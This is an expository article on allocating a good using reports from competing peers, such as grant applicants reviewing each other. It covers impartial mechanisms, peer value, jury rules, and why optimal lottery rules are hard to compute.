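# Peer value, peer ranking and peer prediction: allocating a good on the reports of other agents

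## The problem of judging candidates by the reports of their rivals

A research funder choosing ten projects from a hundred applications often understands the work less well than the applicants do. Researchers in a specialised field read one another's papers, hear one another's talks and have a fair idea of who can deliver what a proposal promises. Distributed peer review is meant to use this knowledge. *Distributed Peer-Review* (2026), a guide from the research assessment coalition CoARA, defines it as a method in which applicants evaluate each other's proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder, ran it alongside an ordinary panel on a humanities call that drew around 140 proposals, according to *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver*, an account by RoRI, the research institute that worked on the trial. In September 2026 UK Research and Innovation,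 the British national funder, included it among eight measures meant to speed up decisions and reduce burden, Salmon (2026) reports in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*.

An applicant who scores a rival's proposal also affects their own prospects, since an award to the rival leaves one fewer for everyone else. Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025), an article on the Volkswagen trial, lists the risk that applicants could give rival proposals unfairly low scores. The researchers saw no sign that this was widespread, but the ranking also excluded outlying scores, so it is hard to tell how fairly applicants would have scored without that safeguard. Applicants were on average as confident in their expertise as the panel's reviewers were in theirs, though confidence is a weak guide to accuracy.

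Economists and computer scientists study procedures of this kind under the names peer selection, peer ranking and peer mechanisms. The survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) gives examples that include course grades, telescope time, aid for poor households, loans for entrepreneurs, jobs for freelancers, an award for the best footballer of the year, and the papacy. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) adds committee selection and AI alignment. In all of these, the voters are also the candidates. Standard voting theory treats voters and candidates as separate groups, and standard auction theory deals with people who report on themselves, for instance on what they would pay for an item. Neither covers a person who has useful information about a competitor and a reason to distort it.

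### Three candidates and one prize

A three-person example, adapted from Olckers and Walsh, shows the problem. Candidates a, b and c compete for one prize. Each nominates any of the others they think deserving, and the candidate with the most nominations wins. A fair draw settles ties. Suppose that, if honest, a would nominate b and c, b would nominate c, and c would nominate a and b. Then b and c would receive two nominations each, and each would win with probability one half.

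Now c leaves b off the ballot, though c's opinion of b has not changed. The count for b falls to one, c still has two, and c wins outright.

| Ballots | Nominations for a | for b | for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | 1 | 2 | 2 | b or c, equal chances |
| c drops b | 1 | 1 | 2 | c |
| b drops c | 1 | 2 | 1 | b |
| b and c drop each other | 1 | 1 | 1 | any of the three, equal chances |
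| Nobody nominates anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | any of the three, equal chances |

Candidate b can make the same calculation. If both act on it, their chances each fall from a half to a third, and a, whom only c had thought deserving, now has the same chance. Under this rule a nomination can only raise someone else's count, so submitting an empty ballot never leaves a candidate worse off, whatever the others do. If all three see this and submit empty ballots, the principal has to choose by lottery.

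Requiring everyone to nominate exactly one other person does not fix the rule. Holzman and Moulin (2013) give a short argument in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*. Suppose every candidate has exactly one nomination and the tie-break favours j. If j moves their vote to another candidate k, then k has two nominations and j loses. So j's vote decides whether j wins, however ties are broken. This gives j a reason to vote dishonestly. If j honestly supports k and k wins, j can take the prize by switching their vote to the candidate left without a nomination. Rankings and numerical grades also tempt candidates to misreport, most strongly about their closest competitor.

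### The terms of the theory

The principal decides who gets the good and wants it to go where it is most valuable. The agents, such as applicants, villagers, colleagues or divisions of a firm competing for a budget, want the good and have information about themselves and each other. A signal is a private observation that an agent can base a report on, such as the impression the agent formed by reading a rival's proposal. An agent's type is everything the agent privately knows, and peer information is the part about the merits of giving the good to others. A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns reports into an allocation, payments or both.

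In *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, Niemeyer and Preusser (2025) combine these pieces in a model with one good. An agent's payoff is 1 with the good and 0 without it. The principal's payoff from giving the good to agent i is between −1 and 1, and nobody observes it initially. The principal can also keep the good, for a payoff of 0. The agents' types may be correlated with these values, and with each other, in any way. This generality matters because, under the more common assumption that types are statistically independent, agents would have nothing to report about one another.

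A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, DIC for short, if honest reporting is optimal for each agent whatever the others know or say. Write $q_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$ for agent i's chance of winning when i reports the type $\theta_i$ and the others report $\theta_{-i}$. DIC then means that

$$q_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \ge q_i(\theta_i', \theta_{-i})$$

for every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $\theta_i'$ and every set of reports by the others. But $\theta_i'$ could just as well have been the true type, so the inequality must also hold with the two exchanged. Both can hold only if the two sides are equal. When the good is all that is at stake, then, an agent's report cannot change that agent's own chance of winning, although it may still decide who among the others wins. In the example above c's chance rose from one half to one with a change of ballot, which is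 why counting nominations fails the test.

Researchers who study selection by nominations call the same property impartiality. The term goes back to *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008), which studies how partners split a joint profit. Partners make no statement about their own shares, which rules out open partiality, and no partner's report affects their own share, which rules out the covert kind, where a partner talks others down to gain indirectly. Impartiality and DIC coincide only if agents care solely about their own prospects. An agent who also wants a friend to win may have reason to lie under an impartial rule.

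DIC is demanding, so some researchers require only that honesty be optimal when everyone else is honest. Suppose the true order of merit is a, then b, then c, and each of the three ranks the other two. The principal learns from a's report that b is better than c, and from c's report that a is better than b. These two reports put b in second place whatever b says, so b gains nothing by lying. If b expects a or c to lie, however, honesty may no longer be optimal for b.

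Prices make people reveal their valuations in an auction, but Niemeyer and Preusser explain why money often fails to solve the problem here. When the good is a sum of money, such as a research grant, an additional payment amounts to a different allocation. A funder that charged applicants for grants, or paid them extra for useful reports, would be redistributing the same budget. Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s that a principal who can make payments, and whose agents have correlated information, can offer each agent bets on what the others know and so learn everything the agents know without leaving them any profit from it. But such bets require exact knowledge of the agents' beliefs, and they are impossible without transfers. In some settings, small payments can still be made alongside the good. In a field experiment that Olckers and Walsh discuss, Hussam and colleagues paid entrepreneurs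 in India for accurate reports when business grants were at stake.

### Rivals, and reports that nobody can check

The word "peer" covers two different difficulties in this literature. Reporters may be rivals for the good, as in everything described so far, or there may be no ground truth, meaning the principal has no independent record of the right answer to check a report against.

Either difficulty can occur without the other. Customers who rate a restaurant are not competing for anything, but no record exists of how good the restaurant really is. Students who mark each other's assignments may well be competing for the top grades, but an instructor could re-mark any of them. Grant applicants who review one another face both difficulties, because they want the same money and no one can look up how good an unfunded project would have been.

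When agents report on their rivals, the allocation rule should keep each agent's report from affecting that agent's own prospects. Such rules work whether or not the reports can be checked. They can use only each agent's peer value, which is the principal's expected value of allocating to that agent given only the other agents' reports. When the ground truth is unavailable, researchers have turned to payments that depend on how one person's report relates to another's, an approach known as peer prediction. Olckers and Walsh point out that "peer" there refers to using several people's reports to keep each of them honest, and that those people are usually assessing something external, such as a product or a future event.

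Solving one of these problems can leave the other unsolved. Applicants who cannot affect their own chance of a grant have no selfish reason to lie, but they also have none to read the proposals carefully. Rewarding them for agreeing with other reviewers does not weaken their wish to see a rival fail. The reward has to outweigh that wish, and a small reward may not be enough when the grant is large.

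The kind of opinion the principal wants also matters. Olckers and Walsh sort the models into three groups. In the first, information is subjective, and people may legitimately differ about who deserves a prize. In the second, information is common, and all who know the facts would agree, as villagers might about which household is poorest. In the third, information is common and the principal also has some way to check it. Payment for honesty has little effect on purely subjective opinions, since anyone can claim that an odd report was sincere.

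### Impartiality, audits and rewards

In their survey, Olckers and Walsh group the proposed remedies under three headings: impartial rules, audits that detect and punish manipulation, and rewards for truthful reports. Most of the theory concerns impartial rules. The survey includes 37 papers on them, and in 21 of these the agents report by making nominations.

A simple way to make grant review more impartial is to divide the applications into two pools and have applicants review only the pool that does not contain their own. Social Science Space mentions that this option works best where proposals are similar. To fully prevent applicants' reviews from affecting their own chances, each pool needs its own share of the awards, fixed in advance. If the pools share a budget, applicants can still free up money for their own pool by scoring the other harshly.

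The three-person version of the divided dollar shows how an impartial rule works and how it can leave some of the money unallocated. Partner 2 reports how much partner 3 deserves relative to partner 1, and partner 3 reports how much partner 2 deserves relative to partner 1. Partner 1's share is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and these two ratios, and the other shares are calculated in the same way. If everyone thinks the others equally deserving, each gets a third. If partner 1 instead reports that partner 2 deserves twice as much as partner 3, and the other reports stay the same, partner 1 still gets 33.3 cents, but partner 2 gets 40 and partner 3 gets 25, leaving 1.7 cents unallocated. De Clippel and colleagues proved that for three partners this is the only impartial rule that follows a consensus when there is one, and that it allocates the whole dollar only when the reports are consistent.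 For four or more partners, they found rules that always allocate the whole dollar.

A more basic limitation is that an impartial rule gives voters no reason to report honestly. Holzman and Moulin observe that every possible ballot is a dominant strategy under such a rule, because no ballot affects the voter's own chance of winning. They therefore set incentives aside and treat each ballot as a disinterested opinion about who should win if the voter does not. This is reasonable if voters mildly prefer telling the truth, as some models assume. Without that preference, a voter is indifferent between an honest report and a random one, and a bad outcome can persist because nobody has a reason to correct it.

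Audits require something to check against, and they make sense when checking everyone is too expensive. In a scheme for poverty aid by Rai, the principal investigates only when a household claims to be poor and its neighbour disagrees. If neighbours know each other's circumstances perfectly and the penalty is large enough, the threat of an audit can be enough to make everyone report honestly, so that no audit takes place. If people make mistakes, however, disagreement does not prove that anyone lied. For student grading, Chakraborty and colleagues have the instructor mark a few scripts and mix them in with those the students grade. The students do not know which scripts these are, so they have reason to grade all of them carefully.

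Rewards can be money or the good itself. One design by Walsh raises a student's grade for grading others well. Merrifield and Saari proposed moving an applicant up the ranking when the applicant's report agrees with the consensus. A reporter who expects the consensus to be biased then does best by reporting with the same bias, a problem that peer prediction is designed to solve. Rewarding applicants with a higher rank also makes their position depend on their own reports, which impartiality forbids. Olckers and Walsh note that one mechanism could combine all three remedies. This is possible provided that the reward is something other than the contested good.

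### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The theorem about the divided dollar is certain to hold for partners who care only about their own share and have definite opinions about the others. The proof does not show the principal whether actual partners meet these assumptions.

Experiments can address that gap by testing whether people know enough about their peers and whether they report what they know. Olckers and Walsh list sixteen empirical studies in which the reporters were themselves eligible for the prize, of which seven were in laboratories, six were in the field and three were observational. In the experiment with Indian entrepreneurs, reports became much less accurate once they influenced who received a grant, so the entrepreneurs knew more than they reported. In Abidjan, Dupas and colleagues asked residents to rank their neighbours by wealth, and the rankings were full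 of cycles and only weakly related to other measures of wealth. An impartial rule might help with the entrepreneurs, but it could do little in Abidjan, where residents don't seem to know much about their neighbours' wealth.

Systems in use show which procedures people will tolerate for years and what they cost to run, but the record is patchy. According to Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*, the Gemini Observatory has used distributed peer review for 10% of its observing time, while the US National Science Foundation tried it for grants in 2013 and did not release the results. Even a decade of smooth operation is weak evidence that the best proposals win, because funders seldom find out what rejected proposals would have produced.

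## Peer value: what it is and why an honest rule can use nothing else

Niemeyer and Preusser (forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*) model n agents who all want the same good. The principal gets $u_i$ from giving the good to agent i and 0 from keeping it. Each agent i has a type $\theta_i$ from a finite set, and the types and values follow a joint probability distribution $\mu$.

Agent A's type may carry a lot of information about B's value, a little about A's own and none about C's. The agents don't have to agree on $\mu$, because it only has to describe the principal's beliefs. The results also apply to an unpleasant task that every agent wants to avoid, and to a divisible budget if $q_i$ is agent i's share instead of its chance of winning.

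### Deriving the peer value

In symbols, agent i's peer value is the expectation of $u_i$ given the others' reports $\theta_{-i}$:

$$p_i(\theta_{-i}) = E[u_i \mid \theta_{-i}].$$

When reports are honest, a mechanism q gives the principal an expected payoff of

$$U(q) = \sum_{\theta} \mu(\theta) \sum_{i} q_i(\theta)\, E[u_i \mid \theta].$$

This formula still uses everyone's information about everyone, including each agent's information about themselves. But under a DIC mechanism agent i's report cannot change agent i's chance of winning, so $q_i(\theta)$ depends on $\theta_{-i}$ alone. Take the part of the sum that belongs to agent i, hold the others' types fixed, and add up over agent i's own possible types first. The chance $q_i$ is the same for all of them, so it moves outside the inner sum:

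$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} q_i(\theta_{-i}) \sum_{\theta_i} \mu(\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\, E[u_i \mid \theta_i, \theta_{-i}].$$

The inner sum averages agent i's value over everything agent i might know. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging a well-informed estimate over the extra information gives back the less informed estimate. The inner sum therefore equals $\mu(\theta_{-i})\, p_i(\theta_{-i})$, and the principal's payoff becomes

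$$U(q) = \sum_{\theta} \mu(\theta) \sum_{i} q_i(\theta_{-i})\, p_i(\theta_{-i}).$$

Agent i's term no longer depends on agent i's own type, although the other agents' terms still do. An applicant's knowledge of their own project can help the principal only if it is also informative about someone else's project, for instance because both projects depend on the same doubtful method.

If the others know nothing about agent i, then $p_i$ equals the principal's initial estimate of $u_i$ whatever they report. If that is true of every agent, the best DIC mechanism is a fixed choice in which the principal gives the good to the agent with the highest initial estimate, or keeps it if no estimate is above 0. Asking the agents to assess themselves adds nothing unless the principal can check what they claim.

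The formula also limits how well any DIC mechanism can do. The chances of winning add up to at most 1, so for any set of reports the principal cannot do better than to give the good to the agent with the highest peer value, or to keep it if all peer values are negative:

$$U(q) \le E\big[\max\{0,\, p_1(\theta_{-1}), \dots, p_n(\theta_{-n})\}\big].$$

### An example with three signals

Suppose agent A is worth +1 or −1 with equal odds. A and two peers each receive a signal about A's worth. Each signal is right with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent. If A is worth +1, both peers receive favourable signals with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If A is worth −1, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. So after two favourable reports, A is worth +1 with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, and the peer value is 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88.

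| Reports of the two peers | A's peer value | Estimate if A's own signal is favourable | Estimate if A's own signal is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Split | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Both unfavourable | −0.88 | −0.60 | −0.97 |

The last two columns show what the principal would believe if A's own signal were available. Their average, weighted by the probability of each signal, equals the peer value, as the derivation requires. For example, after two favourable peer reports, A's own signal is favourable about 76% of the time, so the average is 0.76 × 0.97 + 0.24 × 0.60 ≈ 0.88.

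A DIC mechanism cannot use these columns, because A would report a favourable signal in every case. This does no harm in the top and bottom rows, where A's signal would not change the decision, but it matters when the peers disagree, which happens 32% of the time. If A is the only candidate, the principal can expect 0.30 from the peers' reports alone and would expect 0.40 from all three signals, so a quarter of the achievable value is lost.

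### Why the highest peer value cannot simply win

A's report does not affect A's own peer value, but it does affect the peer values of A's rivals, and so A's rank. Suppose A, B and C compete, and each receives a signal about each of the other two, again right with probability 0.8. If all three report honestly, A and B both have a peer value of 0.88 and C has 0. If the agent with the highest peer value wins, A and B each have an even chance. But if A reports an unfavourable signal about B, B has one favourable and one unfavourable report instead of two favourable ones, so B's peer value drops to 0 and A wins for certain.

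B can do the same to A. If both do it, all three candidates are at 0, and a principal who believes the reports has no reason to prefer anyone. Drawing lots then yields 0.59 on average, whereas honest reports would have yielded 0.88.

To remove the temptation, the principal must commit to treating A the same whatever A says about B. If A wins after praising B, A must also win after criticising B, even when A's criticism would have made C the best choice. These commitments conflict because there is only one good, so in general no DIC mechanism reaches the upper bound. Niemeyer and Preusser propose a mechanism that comes close when no single report changes the ranking much. The principal draws one of the highly ranked agents at random and withholds the good if that agent's own report could have mattered.

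### Juries

The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to separate the judges from the possible winners. In a jury mechanism, the principal divides the agents into jurors and candidates before collecting any reports, and the jurors' reports then decide which candidate gets the good. Jurors cannot win and candidates report nothing, so the mechanism is DIC. It resembles ordinary scientific peer review, where reviewers are supposed to have no stake in the outcome.

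Niemeyer and Preusser prove that a jury mechanism is optimal when there are two agents and the principal may keep the good, and also when there are at most three agents and the principal must give it away.

The two-agent case has a short proof. Agent 1's chance of winning can depend only on agent 2's report, and agent 2's only on agent 1's. The two chances must add up to at most 1 for every pair of reports, including the pair that makes both as high as possible. So if agent 1's chance can reach 0.6, agent 2's can never exceed 0.4. The principal could get the same result by drawing roles at random, with agent 2 judging agent 1 with probability 0.6 and agent 1 judging agent 2 with probability 0.4. A lottery between two juries is never better than the better of the two, so the principal may as well use that one. If the principal must give the good away, the two chances must add up to exactly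 1, so neither can vary with the reports and only a fixed choice remains.

When there are three agents and the principal must give the good away, a change in agent 3's report can only move probability between agents 1 and 2, because no agent's report can affect their own chance. For the same reason, the amount it moves cannot depend on the reports of agents 1 or 2. Each agent therefore acts as a separate judge who divides a fixed amount of probability between the other two. The rule is again a lottery, this time over who serves as the only juror, possibly mixed with some fixed choices.

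Outside these cases, fixed roles can waste information. Suppose three agents each privately observe a yes or a no. They never all observe the same thing, and the six remaining combinations are equally likely. In each combination, one agent is worth 1 to the principal and the other two are worth 0.

| Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes | Agent 3 observes | Agent worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | 1 |
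| yes | yes | no | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 3 |
| yes | no | yes | 3 |

Agent 1 is the right choice whenever agent 2 observes yes and agent 3 observes no, whatever agent 1 observes. Likewise, agent 2 is the right choice when agent 3 observes yes and agent 1 observes no, and agent 3 is when agent 1 observes yes and agent 2 observes no. The principal can therefore award the good by this rule, and no agent's report affects that agent's own chance of receiving it. Under honest reports the good always goes to the right agent, for a payoff of 1.

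With the best jury, the good goes to the right agent with probability only 2/3. If agent 3 is the sole juror, the best rule gives the good to agent 1 after a no and to agent 2 after a yes, which fails only when agent 3 is the right choice. With two jurors, only one candidate is left, and that agent is the right choice with probability 1/3.

The option of keeping the good matters here, even though the principal never uses it when everyone is honest. If the three reports are identical, someone has lied, and the principal gives the good to nobody. If the principal always had to give the good to someone, the three-agent result would apply and no DIC mechanism could do better than 2/3.

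Juries lose much less when one person can judge a large field. If one of a hundred applicants knew exactly how good all the others were, that person could be the juror. The jury would then miss the best applicant only if the juror was the best, which happens one time in a hundred if all are equally likely to be best. The loss is larger in small fields, and when the people with the most useful knowledge are also likely to win.

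### Does dominance ask too much?

Bayesian incentive compatibility is a common, weaker alternative to DIC. It requires honesty to be optimal only on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. An agent's report may then affect their own chance of winning in particular cases, as long as they cannot expect to gain by lying. The derivation of peer value no longer holds, and a rule may be able to use what agents know about themselves.

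Crémer and McLean's bets on what other agents know exploit beliefs in this way, but they require money. Kattwinkel, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms without transfers for fully biased agents*, study what is possible without it. In their model, a principal chooses between options L and R. One agent always wants L and the other always wants R, as when two departments compete for a budget.

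In one of their examples, each of two agents has type 1 or −1 with equal odds. Option L is worth 1 to the principal if the types match and −1 if they differ, and R is worth 0. If the types are independent, the principal can choose L exactly when the reports match. Each agent expects a match half the time whatever they report, so neither gains by lying. The principal then earns 1/2 on average, the most possible.

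Now suppose the types differ 60% of the time. An agent of type 1 who wants L expects a match with probability 0.4 after an honest report and 0.6 after a lie, so the agent lies. Kattwinkel and colleagues prove that the only incentive-compatible rules are then those that ignore the reports. The same is true for any correlation in this example, however slight.

This is because the agents' interests are exactly opposed. Either agent could ignore their type and send a random report, drawn with the same frequencies as their actual types. Under an incentive-compatible rule, neither agent can gain by doing this. But one agent wants L and the other wants R, so any change in the chance of L that hurts one helps the other. Both must therefore be indifferent between all reports, whatever their type. If an agent's beliefs about the rival vary enough from type to type, this indifference must hold against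 each possible type of the rival separately, so the rule cannot respond to reports.

"Enough" here means that the correlation has full rank, the same condition that Crémer and McLean's bets rely on. This much correlation lets a principal who can use money carry out any allocation rule, but it leaves two opposed agents with nothing useful to report when there is no money. The condition can fail even when types are correlated. For example, if both agents receive noisy signals of whether a market is good or bad, and the signals have three or more levels, the correlation falls short of full rank, and an honest rule that responds to reports may still exist.

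Information about others remains essential under the weaker standard. In the budget example, the principal can gain from consulting the departments only if at least one of them knows something about the other's returns. Kattwinkel and colleagues extend this to any number of agents with independent types. If the principal may keep the good and initially expects a value of 0 from giving it to any agent, the principal gains from consulting the agents if and only if some agent's value depends on what another agent knows.

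These results don't settle how much Bayesian rules could add with a hundred applicants whose information is correlated. Two agents competing for one good have exactly opposed interests, but in a larger group A may not care how a given share of the prize is divided between B and C. The main argument for dominance is practical, since a Bayesian rule has to fit the agents' beliefs about each other, which a funder can hardly know, and may fail if applicants suspect one another of lying. Makihara (2026) remarks in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* that dominance provides this robustness "for free" in Niemeyer and Preusser's setting, where agents care only about their own allocation.

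Beliefs also matter more when an agent may not want the good. In *Allocating Common-Value Goods* (2025), an agent's estimate of the good's worth depends on what the agent learns about the others' reports by winning it. The principal can influence that estimate by choosing the rule, but the lack of payments still limits what is feasible.

### Signals from people with no stake

An outside opinion can make some self-knowledge usable. *Selecting a Winner with External Referees* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2023) models candidates who are each equally likely to be suitable or unsuitable. Each candidate receives a signal about themselves, and external referees supply another that is no more accurate. If honesty must be a dominant strategy, however, the principal has to ignore the candidates' claims and rely on the referees. With two candidates and all signals right 80% of the time, the winner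 is then suitable with probability 0.65.

The best Bayesian rule also follows the referees first and uses the candidates' claims only to break ties. When only one candidate claims to be suitable, that candidate wins if both have good referee reports, but wins with a probability of 0.26 if both have bad ones. This low probability keeps the candidates honest, because someone with an unfavourable signal about themselves expects a bad referee report, and in that case a false claim is likely to hurt their chances.

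The gain is small. In this example the chance of a suitable winner rises from 0.65 to 0.66. The gain is largest with three candidates, where it can reach about six percentage points if they know their own suitability perfectly, and Bloch and colleagues find it negligible with ten or more. The penalty for claiming to be suitable applies when all the referee reports are bad, which becomes rare as the number of candidates grows. The principal must also be able to stick to the rule, because once the candidates have made their claims, the principal would do better to believe them.

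*Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (Pereyra and Silva, 2023) finds that self-knowledge matters more when the goods differ in quality, as in college admissions. Each student chooses a track before learning their test score. One track may offer a good college at a moderately high score and nothing below that score, while another requires a higher score for the good college but offers a weaker college at low scores. Students who expect to do well choose the first. If all the goods are of equal quality, however, the best rule ignores the students' choices and uses only their scores, which is consistent with what Bloch and colleagues find for large fields.

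Bloch and colleagues also let each candidate report on one competitor instead of on themselves. When the two kinds of report are equally accurate, self-evaluation does better whenever there are three or more candidates. To discourage candidates from disparaging a strong competitor, the principal has to favour well-reviewed candidates when all the referee reports are bad and be less willing to choose them when some are good. The second situation is far more common, and it is also where the distortion does most damage. With two candidates, peer reports add nothing to the referees' reports.

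This comparison covers only rules that treat a report the same way regardless of who made it, which excludes juries. Suppose the referees are barely better than guessing. Self-evaluation then picks a suitable winner little more than half the time, because the principal has almost nothing to check the candidates' claims against. The principal could do better by making candidate 1 the sole juror and giving the prize to candidate 2 if candidate 1 reports favourably on them, and to candidate 3 otherwise. If candidate 1's signal is right 80% of the time, the winner is suitable with probability 0.65, and candidate 1 has nothing to gain by lying.

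## Why the best possible rule is too complicated to use

A profile is one full set of reports from all agents. If the principal gives the good to agent 1 at one profile, a DIC rule must also give it to agent 1 at every other profile in which the others report the same. Agent 1's opinion of the others is useless at these profiles, because agent 1 gets the good whatever it reports. If the principal instead denies agent 1 the good there, agent 1's report can help choose among the others, but the principal gives up the benefit of agent 1's merit.

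A jury mechanism decides before anyone reports which agents will judge and which can win the good. More flexible rules can decide this differently for each set of reports. But the choice made for one set restricts the choices for others, so the best combination is hard to find.

### Commitments and clashes

Niemeyer and Preusser break a rule down into commitments. A commitment consists of a winner and the reports of all the other agents, for example "agent 1 gets the good if agent 2 reports yes and agent 3 reports no". Two commitments clash if they give the good to different agents at the same profile. The feasibility graph has a vertex (a point) for every commitment and an edge (a line) between every two commitments that clash.

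With two agents who each report yes or no, there are four commitments, because each agent can win if the other reports yes or if the other reports no. Every commitment to agent 1 clashes with every commitment to agent 2. For example, "agent 1 if agent 2 reports yes" and "agent 2 if agent 1 reports yes" clash when both report yes. The graph is therefore a square, with agent 1's commitments at two opposite corners and agent 2's at the other two. A deterministic rule, one without lotteries, is a set of corners with no edge between them. No such set contains commitments to both agents, so at most one agent can ever win, and the other only judges.

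For three agents with yes-or-no reports, the eight profiles correspond to the corners of a cube. Each of the cube's twelve edges connects two profiles that differ in one agent's report, and stands for a commitment to that agent. Two commitments clash if their edges share a corner, so a deterministic rule is a set of edges that share no corners. The rule in the earlier example with three yes-or-no observers uses three edges, one in each direction. They cover six corners and leave out two opposite ones, where all three reports agree and the principal keeps the good. There are 108 deterministic rules for three such agents and 41,025 for four.

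Graph theorists call a set of vertices with no edges between them a stable set, and the deterministic DIC rules are exactly the stable sets of the feasibility graph. A rule with lotteries is a fractional stable set. It gives each commitment a probability, and the probabilities of the commitments that meet at any one profile add up to at most 1:

$$\sum_i q_i(\theta_{-i}) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

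Each commitment also has a weight, $\mu(\theta_{-i})\,p_i(\theta_{-i})$, the probability of the others' reports times the winner's peer value. The best rule has the highest total weight, where each commitment's weight is multiplied by that commitment's probability.

### Seven commitments in a ring

Suppose agents 1 and 2 each report 0 or 1, and agent 3 reports 0, 1 or 2. This gives twelve profiles and sixteen commitments. Niemeyer and Preusser pick out seven of these commitments that form a ring.

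| Commitment | Winner | Reports of the others | Profile (agents 1, 2, 3) where it clashes with the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | agent 1 | agent 2: 0, agent 3: 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | agent 2 | agent 1: 1, agent 3: 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| C | agent 3 | agent 1: 1, agent 2: 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| D | agent 1 | agent 2: 1, agent 3: 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| E | agent 3 | agent 1: 0, agent 2: 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| F | agent 2 | agent 1: 0, agent 3: 2 | 0, 0, 2 |
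| G | agent 3 | agent 1: 0, agent 2: 0 | 0, 0, 0 (with A) |

Within the ring, each commitment clashes only with its two neighbours. Let each of the seven have weight 1 and each of the other nine have weight −1.

A deterministic rule can include at most three of the seven commitments, since a fourth would have to be next to one already chosen. If it includes C, E and G, for example, agents 1 and 2 serve as jurors, and agent 3 wins unless they report 1 and 0. The principal can instead give each of the seven commitments a probability of 1/2, for a total weight of 3.5. At each profile in the table, two commitments meet, and the principal flips a coin between their winners.

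A mixture of deterministic rules cannot match this, because its expected total is an average of totals that are each at most 3. The coin flip has to be part of the rule because the reports determine who it is between. For example, when agents 1 and 2 both report 0, agent 3 wins with probability 1/2 whatever it reports. Agent 3's report determines what happens to the good if agent 3 doesn't win. The good goes to agent 1 if the report is 0 and to agent 2 if the report is 2, and the principal keeps it if the report is 1.

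No DIC rule does better than 3.5. The probabilities of two neighbouring commitments add up to at most 1. Adding the seven inequalities counts every commitment twice, so the seven probabilities add up to at most 3.5. Only one rule reaches this total. If any one commitment is set aside, the other six form three pairs of neighbours whose probabilities add up to at most 3, so the one set aside must have a probability of at least 1/2. This holds for all seven commitments, and the probabilities of two neighbours add up to at most 1, so each probability is exactly 1/2.

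If all twelve profiles are equally likely, a weight of 1 corresponds to at most 1/6 on the principal's payoff scale. The lottery is then worth 0.58, and the best deterministic rule is worth 0.50.

### When lotteries are needed

A DIC mechanism is extreme if it is not a mixture of other DIC mechanisms. A mixture is never better than the best mechanism in it, so every environment has an optimal mechanism that is extreme. Each extreme mechanism is also the only optimal one in some environment, so the principal cannot rule any of them out in advance.

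Deterministic DIC mechanisms are all extreme. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that these are the only extreme mechanisms if there are two agents or if every agent has exactly two types. If there are at least three agents and at least one has three or more types, some environments require a lottery like the one above.

The proof depends on odd holes, which are rings with an odd number of vertices, at least five, in which each vertex has edges only to its two neighbours. On an even ring, giving every commitment a probability of 1/2 is a mixture of two deterministic rules, one that takes every other commitment and one that takes the rest. An odd ring can't be split this way, because two neighbours would end up in the same set. A theorem that Chvátal published in 1975 and the Strong Perfect Graph Theorem of 2006 together imply that some lotteries are not mixtures of deterministic rules exactly when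 the graph, or its complement, contains an odd hole. The complement has edges where the original has none, and for feasibility graphs it never contains an odd hole.

With two agents, the commitments in a ring alternate between agent 1 and agent 2, so their number is even. The number is also even with two types per agent. Around the ring, each agent's report changes exactly at the commitments to that agent and must return to its starting value, which takes an even number of changes when there are only two types. This argument fails with a third type. In the ring of seven, agent 3's report goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, which takes three changes.

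A ring of five is also impossible, because some agent would have only one commitment in it and that agent's report could not change back. The shortest possible odd hole therefore has length seven, so a lottery can beat the best deterministic rule by at most a sixth on a single odd hole. More complicated graphs could allow larger gains.

Odd holes also limit where an extreme mechanism can use lotteries, meaning probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If the commitments with such probabilities are grouped by the edges that connect them, every group contains an odd hole. Conversely, a mechanism that uses only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 is extreme if every such group contains an odd hole.

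For three or more agents, Niemeyer and Preusser also prove that the share of extreme mechanisms that are deterministic shrinks to zero as every agent's number of types grows. This is a statement about the number of mechanisms. A funder cannot infer from it how often a lottery would be best in practice, or by how much. The proof also gives only a weak guarantee for moderate numbers of types. If each of n agents has at least m types, with m at least 6, there are at least

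$$1 + \frac{m-2}{3(n+1)^9}$$

times as many extreme mechanisms as deterministic ones. With three agents, this ensures that half of them are random only once each agent has about 786,000 types. The true share could be much higher, since this is a lower bound.

### Finding the best rule

If lotteries are allowed, the best rule is the solution to a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are linear. The time a computer needs to solve one grows moderately with its size. But this programme has one variable for every commitment and one constraint for every profile, and both numbers grow very rapidly as agents are added.

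| Agents | Types per agent | Profiles | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 20 | 2 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 6.3 × 10³¹ |

A firm with three divisions could compute its best rule on a laptop, but a funder with a hundred applicants could not write the problem out in this form, even with only two types per applicant. Two types is also far too few for anyone who scores several proposals. The funder would also need a probability for every profile. Niemeyer and Preusser call exactly optimal mechanisms "impractically complex".

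Niemeyer and Preusser prove that finding the best deterministic rule, meaning one without lotteries, is NP-hard even with three agents. An efficient method for finding it would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems, and no such method exists unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Because the number of agents is fixed, the difficulty comes from the growing number of types.

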